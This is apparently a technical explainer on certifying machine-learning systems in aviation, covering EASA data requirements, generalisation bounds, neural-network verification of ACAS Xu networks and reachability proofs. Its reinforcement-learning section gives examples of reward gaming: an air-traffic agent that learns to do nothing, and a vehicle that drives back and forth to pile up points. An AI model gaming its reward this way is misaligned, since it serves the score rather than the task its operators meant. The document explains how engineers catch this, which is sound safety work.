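Once the ranges are fixed, the data for this function are easy to get because the table holds the right answer for every state on the grid. Christensen and colleagues therefore use the whole table for training, validation and testing. This would normally be a serious mistake, but here the network is meant to memorise the table. On average, their horizontal networks reproduced the table's advice in 99.65% of states and their vertical networks in 97.77%, leaving roughly 7,500 wrong states out of 2.2 million and 800,000 out of 36 million, respectively. Because the check covers the entire grid, the team can identify these states and store the correct advice for them separately.

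### Data in place of a specification

Engineers cannot check a runway detector this way. An image with a million pixels is a list of at least a million brightness values, and nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the lists that show a runway, even though people can recognise one when it is wet, when its markings have worn away or when a cloud's shadow covers half of it. Engineers can require each corner of the detected outline to lie within a few pixels of the true corner, but the true corner is defined as the point where a person or a survey placed it in that particular image.

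The labelled images serve as a specification, so a misplaced label is a wrong requirement. EASA asks applicants to record where each image came from and how it was labelled and processed. Its list of likely errors includes collecting data with a different camera from the one used in service, taking all the data from a single source, and deleting unusual images mistaken for bad data.

The ODD is also harder to write for a camera. Its writers have to replace "good visibility" with measurable image properties, such as contrast, and add properties that no pilot would mention, such as blur from a vibrating camera mount. Some conditions cannot be measured at all. The network never receives "light rain" as an input, but the data must include it, so someone has to note the weather when the camera records.

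### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete if it covers every part of the ODD, and representative if it covers those parts in the proportions that the system will meet in service. EASA suggests testing completeness by dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the data points in each. Suppose the company uses ten bands of distance, five of brightness, five of height relative to the normal descent path, eight directions of the sun and three runway surfaces. This makes 6,000 boxes, so 60,000 images would average ten per box. If a box is empty, the team knows which conditions to photograph next.

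This works only for a few parameters. With five more, each in five bands, there would be almost 19 million boxes, more than 300 for every image, and nearly all of them would be empty however carefully the team collected its data. Another suggestion is principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into the two or three combinations that vary most, so engineers can plot the data and look for holes. A hole in the plot is a useful warning, but data that fill the plot can still have gaps in the dimensions the plot leaves out.

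EASA points to standard statistical tests for representativeness, which compare the distribution of a parameter in the data with the distribution expected in service. Suppose a detector misses the runway in 0.5% of ordinary images and in 10% of images with low sun. If 3% of the test images have low sun, the measured error rate is about 0.8%. If 30% of images in service have low sun, the error rate there will be about 3.4%. The test set is complete in the sense that it includes low sun, but it has too few such images to be representative, so it understates the error rate in service.

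Completeness and representativeness can conflict. When a team collects extra images of rare conditions to make its dataset complete, those conditions make up a larger share of the dataset than they do of operation. If the team knows how often each condition occurs, it can correct for this by measuring the error rate separately in each condition and weighting the results by those frequencies.

Simple parameters such as brightness do not capture everything in an image, and EASA accepts that nobody can list all possible backgrounds. The team can instead use a separate program to estimate whether a data set comes from the expected distribution. They can test this program on data known to come from that distribution and data known not to, without labelling any of it. The program's reliability depends on which examples of unsuitable data the team thought to try.

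### What a generalisation bound says

A network may perform worse in service than on its test set. A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on this drop in performance that holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA asks for quantifiable bounds and expects extensive testing alongside the theory.

One of the simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. If the n test images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images in service, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

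true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 10,000 images and 99% confidence, n is 10,000 and δ is 0.01. The natural logarithm of 1/δ is about 4.605, and dividing it by 2n and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.0152. If the network fails on 100 of the images, its measured error rate is 1%, and the company can state with 99% confidence that the true rate is at most about 2.5%.

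The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so a margin of 0.1 percentage points would take about 2.3 million independent images. Other formulas give tighter limits when errors are rare. If the network makes no errors on 10,000 images, an exact calculation gives a limit of about 0.05% instead of 1.5%. But this is still a rate per image, which is very different from a failure rate per flight hour.

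The assumption of independence is the easiest to break. Suppose the 10,000 images are video frames from 20 approaches, 500 from each. Consecutive frames show the same runway in the same light through the same windscreen, so if the network fails on one, it will probably fail on the next. In the extreme case, where it gets every frame of an approach right or every frame wrong, the company has only 20 independent results, and the margin grows from 1.5 to 34 percentage points. Nothing in the formula shows that 10,000 is the wrong value for n.

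A related mistake is to divide individual frames at random between training and testing. The test set then contains images almost identical to those in the training set, so a high score may reflect memorization. Putting all frames from a flight in the same set avoids this, and putting all frames from an airport in the same set also tests whether the network can handle a runway it has never seen. EASA allows some overlap between the sets for low-criticality functions but expects strict independence at higher levels of criticality.

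The formula also requires the company to choose the network before it looks at the test results. If the company tries 1,000 networks on the same test set and keeps the best, that network may have scored highest by luck. Allowing for this raises the margin from 1.5 to 2.4 points. The process therefore has a separate validation set for choosing between candidates.

The same reasoning shows why bounds based on training data are so weak. Training in effect chooses among all the networks that the weights could describe. A small network with 11,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2³⁵²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. With 10,000 training images, a bound that allows for all of them has a margin of about 350 percentage points, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Researchers have found much tighter bounds, but Christensen and colleagues note that even EASA acknowledges in its guidance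 that they are typically too loose for large networks. Proposed Issue 03 splits the objective into an estimate before training and a check of the trained model afterwards.

### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find out which of these methods work in practice. Airbus Protect, LNE (a French testing laboratory) and Numalis (a software company) carried it out. They tried the methods on three applications: transcribing air traffic control radio, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and reproducing the ACAS Xu tables.

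The MLEAP Consortium's *MLEAP Final Report* (May 2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. No method the consortium tested could isolate even a few of them. The methods "remain fuzzy in the information they provide" and need rigorous expert analysis. Several gave useful results on tables and images, but the experiments on speech data did not. The consortium recommends combining methods and using the trained network's errors to find what the data lack.

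Generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. This is a problem for applicants, because the image networks that most need a bound are usually deep. A collision-avoidance network is small, but it has less need of a bound because its table makes an exhaustive check possible. Some measures that researchers use to predict generalisation also gave better values to networks that generalised worse.

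The test-set bound is more practical for a runway detector because its margin does not depend on the size of the network, but it makes the quality of the test set decisive. The MLEAP Consortium adds that an average such as 95% accuracy means little until engineers know how the errors in the remaining 5% of cases are distributed. If they all occur on one kind of runway, the detector may be useless on those runways.

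These findings come from three applications and do not rule out better methods. But the consortium was looking for methods that EASA could recommend, which makes its negative results more convincing. An applicant should expect to defend its data with expert argument supported by several measurements, because no single score will be enough.

### From the trained model to the aircraft

Evidence about a trained network applies to the version installed on the aircraft only if both behave the same way. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a company developing visual landing systems, calls it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after installation. Engineers often store weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. If a collision-avoidance network scores a weak left turn at 0.512 and a strong left turn at 0.509, rounding both to 0.51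 creates a tie, and the advice may change.

The applicant has to document each such conversion and show that it does not degrade the network. It then reruns the test set on the target computer and measures timing there. Christensen and colleagues timed their system, including the stored corrections, at 20 to 46 millionths of a second per advisory on a desktop processor, while ACAS X updates its advice about once a second. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a problem, though these timings were not taken on the target hardware. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, any later change of computer requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds.

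### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the system, usually called an agent, learns without labelled answers. It tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts it to maximise its reward over time.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that learns to direct aircraft through simulated British airspace. The simulator predicts flight paths using data from more than 20 million real flights. The agent receives distances, bearings and vertical separations, and can tell aircraft to turn, climb or descend. It is rewarded for keeping aircraft on their planned routes and apart from each other, and for avoiding excessive or back-and-forth commands.

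The simulator and its scenarios replace the labelled data, so the team has to check them as it would check images, including whether the scenarios cover the ODD in realistic proportions. Independence is easier to arrange, because a simulator can generate 10,000 separate encounters. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to the finished agent, but only for traffic that behaves as it does in the simulator. Completeness is harder to ensure because the agent's commands determine which situations it meets next. A full range of starting positions therefore does not guarantee a full range of later ones.

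The reward serves as the agent's requirement, and a plausible reward can be wrong. Suppose the agent loses 30 points for the detours and commands needed to resolve a conflict, and 100 points if two aircraft get too close. If doing nothing has a one-in-five chance of bringing them too close, the agent will lose 20 points on average by doing nothing, so it learns to do nothing. With these penalties, it will accept any risk below 30%. For it to act on a risk of one in a thousand, the penalty for letting aircraft get too close would have to exceed 30,000 points. With a penalty that large, the agent may send aircraft on long detours to avoid conflicts that would almost never happen.

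Engineers cannot see a mistake in the reward from the training record, because the average reward rises as the agent gets better at the wrong task. They can find it by measuring what they care about, such as losses of separation, extra distance and the number of commands, and comparing each with its own requirement. Watching individual runs also helps. For example, a vehicle that earns points for every metre it moves towards its goal and loses none for moving away can drive back and forth forever with an excellent score.

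*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for building machine-learning safety arguments to reinforcement learning. The adapted process is iterative, which suits reinforcement learning because developers often discover what the reward should have been by seeing what the agent does. The worked example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a target without a collision, so the process has not yet been tested on anything close to the complexity of air traffic.

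ACAS X depends on similar choices even when no reinforcement learning is involved, because its designers set penalties for collisions and unnecessary alerts before they computed the tables. A network trained to copy a table reflects the balance between those penalties, even though it is never given the penalties themselves.

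## Proving properties of a trained neural network

A computer can compare a collision-avoidance network with its table at every grid point, but an aircraft in flight is almost never exactly at a grid point. Network verification deals with the inputs in between by proof. An engineer chooses a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

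where f is the trained network with its weights fixed. X might contain every situation in which the intruder is straight ahead and closer than some distance, and Y every set of scores in which "clear of conflict" does not win. The verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output falls outside Y) or stops without an answer.

### A network small enough to check by hand

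Take a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) function replaces negative values with zero, so ReLU(0.7) is 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) is 0. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The method therefore bounds the sum by 2, which does not prove that it is at most 1.5. The bound is loose because the method treats the neurons as independent, although both could output 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time.

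Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. From 0 to 1, the first neuron outputs at most 1 and the second outputs 0, so y is at most 1. From −1 to 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two halves cover the whole range, so the property holds.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds for a region and, if they are too loose to prove the property, divides the region and bounds each piece. It discards the pieces it has proved and divides the others again. It also runs the network on promising inputs to look for a counterexample. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.9, the verifier would soon have tried x = 1, where y is 1.

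Most leading verifiers start with better bounds than intervals. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels, which proves the property without splitting. This method, called linear bound propagation, does better because it writes both lines in terms of the same x. The bound still isn't exact, since at x = 0 it is 1 and the true output is 0. In a deep network such slack builds up from layer to layer, so verifiers still need to split.

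Verifiers can split either the inputs or the neurons. Splitting the inputs suits a network with five inputs. An image has thousands, so the verifier instead picks a neuron whose sum could be positive or negative and treats the two cases separately. A neuron whose sum has the same sign throughout the input region doesn't need splitting, so the number of neurons with an undecided sign affects the difficulty more directly than the total number.

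A verifier is sound if every answer it gives is correct, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval bounds alone are sound but incomplete, as the example showed. Splitting can make the method complete for ReLU networks, because fixing every neuron's case reduces the network to a linear formula that a computer can maximise exactly. Random testing can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist.

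### Solvers, and why the problem is hard

To check whether any input breaks the property, a solver-based verifier writes the problem as equations and inequalities and searches for a solution. In the example, it looks for an x between −1 and 1 with y above 1.5. If only the first neuron is active, y equals x, which is at most 1. If only the second is active, y equals −x, which is also at most 1. If both are active or both are inactive, x and y must both be 0. No case gives a y above 1.5, so there is no counterexample.

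Each additional neuron doubles the number of cases, so checking them all is infeasible for a network with 300 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier of the same name that avoids checking most of them. The verifier extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities. It lets a neuron's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU function, then repairs the violations one by one. It splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the possible values of other neurons, and after Reluplex had split about 10% of the neurons, the rest often needed no splitting.

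The same paper proves that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem in which the task is to make each of several variables true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause names three variables or their opposites, and holds if at least one of the three is true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, then

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it does not. A network can add up these values, and its output reaches the number of clauses only if some choice of variables satisfies them all. A verifier that ran in polynomial time on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem in polynomial time, and nobody knows an algorithm that does.

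This does not prove that verification needs exponential time, because whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms is still an open question (P versus NP). NP-completeness also concerns the hardest cases, and the networks engineers want to use may be easier to verify.

### The first ACAS Xu proofs

Before Reluplex, specialised tools could handle only very small networks, such as one with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 neurons in six hidden layers. Each network covers one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The best advisory has the lowest score, the reverse of the table's convention.

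They first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex solved all eight, none in more than 93 seconds. The best of the others, the commercial optimiser Gurobi, solved three. They then checked ten properties of the kind an engineer might want for certification:

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
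| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. In similar conditions, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never clear of conflict | 42 for each | Proved on all | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
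| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | No result |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 for each | Proved | 83 hours |

The violation of property 8 was a real fault. Reluplex found a situation in which the network's advice differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

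Property 2 failed because it was a poor requirement, a validation mistake that the verification correctly exposed. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn advisory, "clear of conflict" can have the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable.

### What verifiers can do in 2026

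*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results of an annual contest. The organisers run every verifier on the same problems, using cloud computers of equal cost.

The ACAS Xu networks are now among the easier problems. The competition checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, making 186 queries, each with a 116-second limit. Three verifiers (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) settled all 186. PyRAT proved property 1 in less than three seconds on every network, whereas Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the networks where it succeeded. The newer verifiers could use graphics processors, so better algorithms don't account for the whole difference.

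Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, is false. α,β-CROWN took 0.37 seconds to find a case in which the network advises a strong turn despite a large vertical separation.

The verifiers proved 139 of the 186 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. Of these, 39 are violations of property 2, the poor requirement, so the total does not mean that the networks have 47 dangerous faults. Properties 3 and 4 account for three violations each. Katz and colleagues had proved both properties on the 42 networks they meant them for, so these six violations must come from the three networks they left out. The remaining two are violations of properties 7 and 8, one each.

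The results also show how much splitting contributes. The entrant SuperSimple is a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples and propagates linear bounds but never splits. It settled 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu queries.

Across the main part of the competition, the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, or 94%. Its success varied widely between kinds of network:

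| Network | Parameters | Queries | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers, a newer type of image network | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Predictors of remaining life for aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 | 62 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 36, all by counterexample |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
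| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

These percentages do not predict how often a verifier would succeed on an applicant's network. The people who proposed the vision transformer problems removed those that a basic method could already prove, so the rest are harder than average. However, the tools' developers voted on which problems entered the main track and could tune their tools to them.

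Another verifier, ACT, returned proofs for all 200 vision transformer queries. This result needs independent confirmation because the proposers had removed problems with known counterexamples, so the test could hardly expose a false proof. ACT also received penalties for ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems.

### Is verification limited to small networks?

Four verifiers have proved properties of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, which is therefore out of date as a general limit. The objection still has some force, because size is only part of the difficulty. Some of the VGG16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, and such a proof is very little evidence of how a runway detector behaves in rain.

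Katz and colleagues found that proof time rose quickly with the size of the input region. They tested local robustness, meaning that the advice stays the same for every input within a distance δ of a chosen one. For one ACAS Xu input, the proof took 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and about four hours at δ = 0.1, which is about 2,400 times as long for a region ten times as wide in each of its five dimensions.

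Local robustness matters most for image networks because it is one of the few properties engineers can state without defining what a runway looks like. They take a labelled image, allow each pixel to change slightly, and require the network's answer to stay the same. Researchers can train networks to make this easier to prove, but the networks lose some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a network trained this way that classifies 83.5% of its test images correctly. A verifier proved that the network was both correct and robust on 66.0% of the images when each colour value could change by up to 2 parts in 255. The verifier ran out of time on another 6.6%. Even a perfect verifier could not have raised the proved share above about 73%, because the network itself fails on the remaining images.

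Levy and Perl also object that these methods need access to the network's weights. This is a serious obstacle for a regulator examining a proprietary model, but less so in aviation, where the applicant usually has the weights or can require them from a supplier.

An alternative is to sample small changes to an input and estimate the probability of a wrong answer from the network's confidence scores. On ACAS Xu networks, these estimates came within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact calculation. The method does not need access to the network's weights, but it assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. An error of nearly 1% is far too large to establish the very low failure rates required of a collision-avoidance system, though it may be acceptable for comparing two networks.

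### Rounding and faulty verifiers

A proof normally treats the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer stores each number to a limited number of digits. In the small example, the maximum of y is exactly 1, so the property "y is at most 1" holds. If a processor rounds a result to 1.0000001, the running program violates that property even though the proof is correct for real numbers.

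Verifiers also round numbers. Reluplex used ordinary computer arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this check increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT goes further by accounting for rounding errors when it runs on a conventional processor.

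The organisers tightened the competition's rules in 2026. They had previously accepted counterexamples that broke a property within a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property while another disproved a slightly relaxed version of it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample now has to lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only when they allow a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another verifier's proof.

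An engineer can often account for rounding by proving that the right advisory beats the others by a large enough margin. Suppose that rounding on the avionics computer changes each score by at most 0.001. If a verifier proves that the right advisory beats every other by more than 0.002 throughout a region, rounding cannot change the advice there. The margin is too small near the boundary between two advisories, where their scores are almost equal, so the engineer also has to show that either advisory would be safe there.

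Ordinary programming mistakes are probably a greater danger than rounding. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from the winner. PyRAT and Vibecheck had none. Vibecheck came second overall, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool.

To catch such mistakes, the organisers include problems with known answers. One set consists of 3-SAT problems converted into networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof, and four verifiers got all 100 right. Another contains counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. An applicant can also run two independently written verifiers, though they may share an error if they use the same method. The organisers eventually want to require each verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. An authority would then have to trust only the checker,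 which can be much simpler than the verifier.

### Properties that cover only part of the behaviour

A network could satisfy all ten ACAS Xu properties and still turn an aircraft the wrong way in a situation that none of them covers. Adding properties helps, but it is hard to know when there are enough. In 2026 the competition included 50 queries about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, which roughly means that an output moves in only one direction as an input increases. Four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. These networks are among the most studied in the field, yet the new queries revealed behaviour that the original ten properties had not described. The violations may be harmless, since good collision-avoidance advice need not be monotonic.

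For ACAS X, the table already serves as a complete requirement at the grid points. Christensen and colleagues use this in their August 2026 study of "Safety Nets", which combine a network with a table of its mistakes:

1. Train the network on the entire table.
2. Run it at every grid point and compare its advice with the table's.
3. Store the correct advice for each point where they differ.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point. If the small table has an entry for that point, use it, and otherwise use the network.

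The combined system matches the original table at every grid point by construction, even if the network is poor. A poor network only makes the table of corrections larger. Christensen and colleagues also base an assurance argument on this guarantee.

Most of the study is a search for the network design with the smallest total size. The researchers varied the number of layers, the neurons per layer, the activation function (the fixed function each neuron applies to its sum) and the form of the output, and trained every combination five times. Three to five hidden layers with 50 to 100 neurons each worked best, and plain ReLU did better than two newer activation functions. Small networks made far fewer mistakes when they learned only which advisory was best, rather than every advisory's score. Training the final networks took 77 hours for the horizontal system and 269 hours for the vertical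 one.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points where the networks alone are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

One MiB is slightly more than a million bytes. Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4,096 MiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, and find them about 860 and 18 times smaller. Both systems would fit in the 512 megabytes of the flight computer they use as a benchmark.

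That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because the larger figure belongs to a much larger table. If each score takes four bytes, the research tables that these networks reproduce would occupy about 41 MiB and 1,250 MiB, and the reductions would be roughly ninefold and sixfold.

A Safety Net also returns only the winning advisory and discards the scores. A plain list with one byte for the winner at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both lists are smaller than the corresponding Safety Nets and need no neural network.

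The vertical system is so large mainly because each correction takes about 280 bytes in the current software. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format of 17 bytes per correction would reduce the total to about 20 MiB, which is smaller than the plain list but still more than half its size. At 17 bytes each, corrections save space only if the network is wrong at fewer than about one grid point in 17. Nobody has yet shown that a network can stay below that error rate on the full ACAS Xu table. The researchers present their results as a demonstration of the method, not as a size estimate for the real system.

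The team can easily account for rounding on the aircraft's computer by repeating the whole comparison on the target hardware and storing any new differences. There are about 39 million grid points, and running the system on all of them would take about half an hour at the speeds measured on a desktop processor.

### Between the grid points

The guarantee holds only at the grid points. In flight, a Safety Net rounds every situation to the nearest grid point, so the network receives only checked inputs. But the nearest point may not represent the real situation well. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the direction to the intruder. If they are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can change the direction by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, that moves its apparent position sideways by nearly 1,600 feet.

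The original table-based systems instead interpolate between grid points, blending the scores of the surrounding points according to how close each one is. A Safety Net may therefore give different advice between grid points from the system it is supposed to reproduce, and the study does not measure how often this happens or how much it matters.

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version that used formal verification to cover the gaps. Its developers divided the input space into boxes with grid points at the corners. For each box, a verifier checked whether all the advice the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. If the verifier could not prove this, the box went into the table of corrections. A fast method based on linear bounds handled most boxes, and slower solvers, including Reluplex, tried the remainder. The proof covered continuous regions, but only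 for a restricted case in which both aircraft flew at fixed speeds and the time until loss of vertical separation was zero, and even this case required 304,000 boxes.

Today's verifiers could probably go much further. The horizontal research grid has about two million boxes, so at one second per box one computer would take 23 days, and several computers could share the work. The vertical grid has about 33 million boxes and would take one computer about a year at the same rate. The full ACAS Xu table is far larger, and nobody has published such a proof for it. Even a complete proof would cover only one piece of advice at a time, and would not show that following the advice from second to second keeps the aircraft apart.

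## Proving that a learned controller keeps the aircraft safe

A collision-avoidance network can give advice that suits the aircraft's positions at each moment and still lead to a collision. Suppose the intruder is slightly higher and the network advises a descent. The pilot reacts three seconds late and is still following an earlier instruction to climb, so the aircraft rises through the intruder's altitude. The intruder is now lower, and the network switches to advising a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. The pattern repeats, keeping the aircraft at nearly the same height until they collide.

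To exclude such cases, engineers have to verify the closed loop, which is the controller and the aircraft affecting each other over time. They start with a set of situations and use a network verifier to find every piece of advice the network could give in them. They then use the equations of motion to work out every situation that could follow one second later. They repeat both steps from each new set, checking each time whether it includes a collision.

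### Following a region through time

This method is called reachability analysis, and one variable is enough to show how it works. Let x be an aircraft's distance from its intended track, and let the controller apply a correction u at each step:

x(next) = x + u, with u = −0.5x

Suppose x starts anywhere in [0.8, 1.2]. Substituting for u gives x(next) = 0.5x, so the range shrinks to [0.4, 0.6] after one step and [0.2, 0.3] after two.

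A tool that treats x and u as unrelated calculates a much wider range for x. It takes u to lie anywhere in [−0.6, −0.4] and adds the two ranges, which gives [0.2, 0.8]. The next step gives [−0.2, 0.7]. The lower end combines x = 0.2 with u = −0.4, a correction that the controller makes only when x is 0.8. At every step the true range halves and the calculated one grows by half, so after ten steps the true range is about 0.0004 units wide and the calculated one about 23.

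The calculated range always contains the true one, so if it includes no unsafe value, the system is safe. A failed proof does not show that the system is unsafe, because the calculated range can also include values the system never reaches. For example, if crossing to the other side of the track (x below 0) is unsafe, the naive calculation cannot rule out a crossing after two steps, although it never happens.

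The best remedy is to keep u written in terms of x, as linear bounds do inside a network. Aircraft motion is not linear, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes tools that represent it with polynomials plus a small interval for the error. Tools also split the starting region. Splitting [0.8, 1.2] at 1.0 narrows the naive first step from [0.2, 0.8] to [0.3, 0.7]. With many variables, splitting takes much more computation, since halving the range of each of twelve variables makes 4,096 pieces.

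If the region stops changing from one step to the next, no new situation can arise, and the proof holds for all later times.

### Proofs for compressed collision-avoidance networks

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) applied reachability analysis to the open-source vertical and horizontal systems that Christensen and colleagues later used for their Safety Nets. The networks were small, with five hidden layers of 25 neurons. To prove safety, Julian and Kochenderfer had to rule out near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

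| | Vertical system | Horizontal system |
|---|---|---|
| Cells covering the situations | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions put to the network verifier | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Processor time for those questions | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
| Assumed intruder | Flies level | Flies straight at 185 ft/s, against 200 ft/s for the protected aircraft |
| Separation proved | 390 ft vertically when the aircraft lose horizontal separation | 1,046 ft horizontally |

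In both cases the region eventually stopped changing, so the guarantee has no time limit.

The vertical proof tolerated considerable error in the model. It assumed that a pilot told to climb accelerates upwards at 12.2 ft/s², and it still held when the acceleration could differ by 5 ft/s² either way, but failed at 6 ft/s². It also failed when the pilot's response was delayed by three seconds, because the network kept reversing its advice as in the opening example. A simple rule blocking a second reversal restored the proof.

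The horizontal proof held when both aircraft flew exactly as assumed, but failed once their turn rates could vary slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then lowered the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often and tolerated a variation of 0.2 degrees per second. An intruder turning at that rate takes half an hour to complete a circle, whereas the model used to compute the table allowed turns of one degree per second. The method could not prove safety with a 5% position error, or when both aircraft flew at the same speed.

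### Searching backwards from a collision

A proof for one pair of speeds does not cover any other pair. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to cover the full range of speeds for the 45 prototype networks that Katz and colleagues had tested. They worked backward from every possible near mid-air collision, one second at a time, to find the situations that could have led to it. A search ended when no earlier situation remained, or when it reached a starting point outside the system's ten-mile range.

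They rounded each situation to a grid before running the network, which left only a finite number of inputs to run. This works for a network of any size. They assumed conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, immediate compliance with its advice, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

The search found collisions within a minute, and they still occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding. In one, a faster intruder approaches from behind while the protected aircraft is moving out of the intruder's path, and the network turns the aircraft back into it. Katz and colleagues had proved that these networks raise an alert when an intruder is directly ahead, but that property does not cover where a series of turns will lead.

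Bak and Tran proved, in 32 minutes on a large server, that the rounded system is safe when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s (about 590 to 710 knots). Those speeds are faster than an airliner normally cruises, so the result is of little use for a slow uncrewed aircraft. They found another collision at 964 ft/s. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at these speeds can cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in under half a second, so the analysis would also need to cover the time between checks.

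The rounded prototype system passed in about a minute at the speeds Julian and Kochenderfer used. Safety at one pair of speeds is therefore weak evidence of safety at others.

Random simulation would have missed many of these failures. Batches of 1.5 million encounters produced an average of 17 collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when they were converging vertically. A team would need about 14 such batches to expect one collision between vertically converging aircraft.

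### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Engineers can avoid following a region step by step if they find a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones. Such a function, B, is a barrier certificate if it satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) < 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(x) ≥ 0, then B(x(next)) ≥ 0

The system starts where B is at least zero and can never leave that region, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In the earlier example, B(x) = x is enough. It is positive throughout [0.8, 1.2] and negative on the wrong side of the track, and 0.5x is at least zero whenever x is. This proves that the system is safe for all time, which the naive intervals could not prove even for two steps. When time is continuous, the third condition can require B to be increasing wherever it equals zero.

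A Lyapunov certificate V shows that a system settles at a target, here x = 0:

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else
- V(x(next)) < V(x) whenever x is not 0

The function V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov certificate here because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value. A Lyapunov certificate can show that an autopilot returns to its track, and a barrier certificate can show that it stays clear of terrain on the way.

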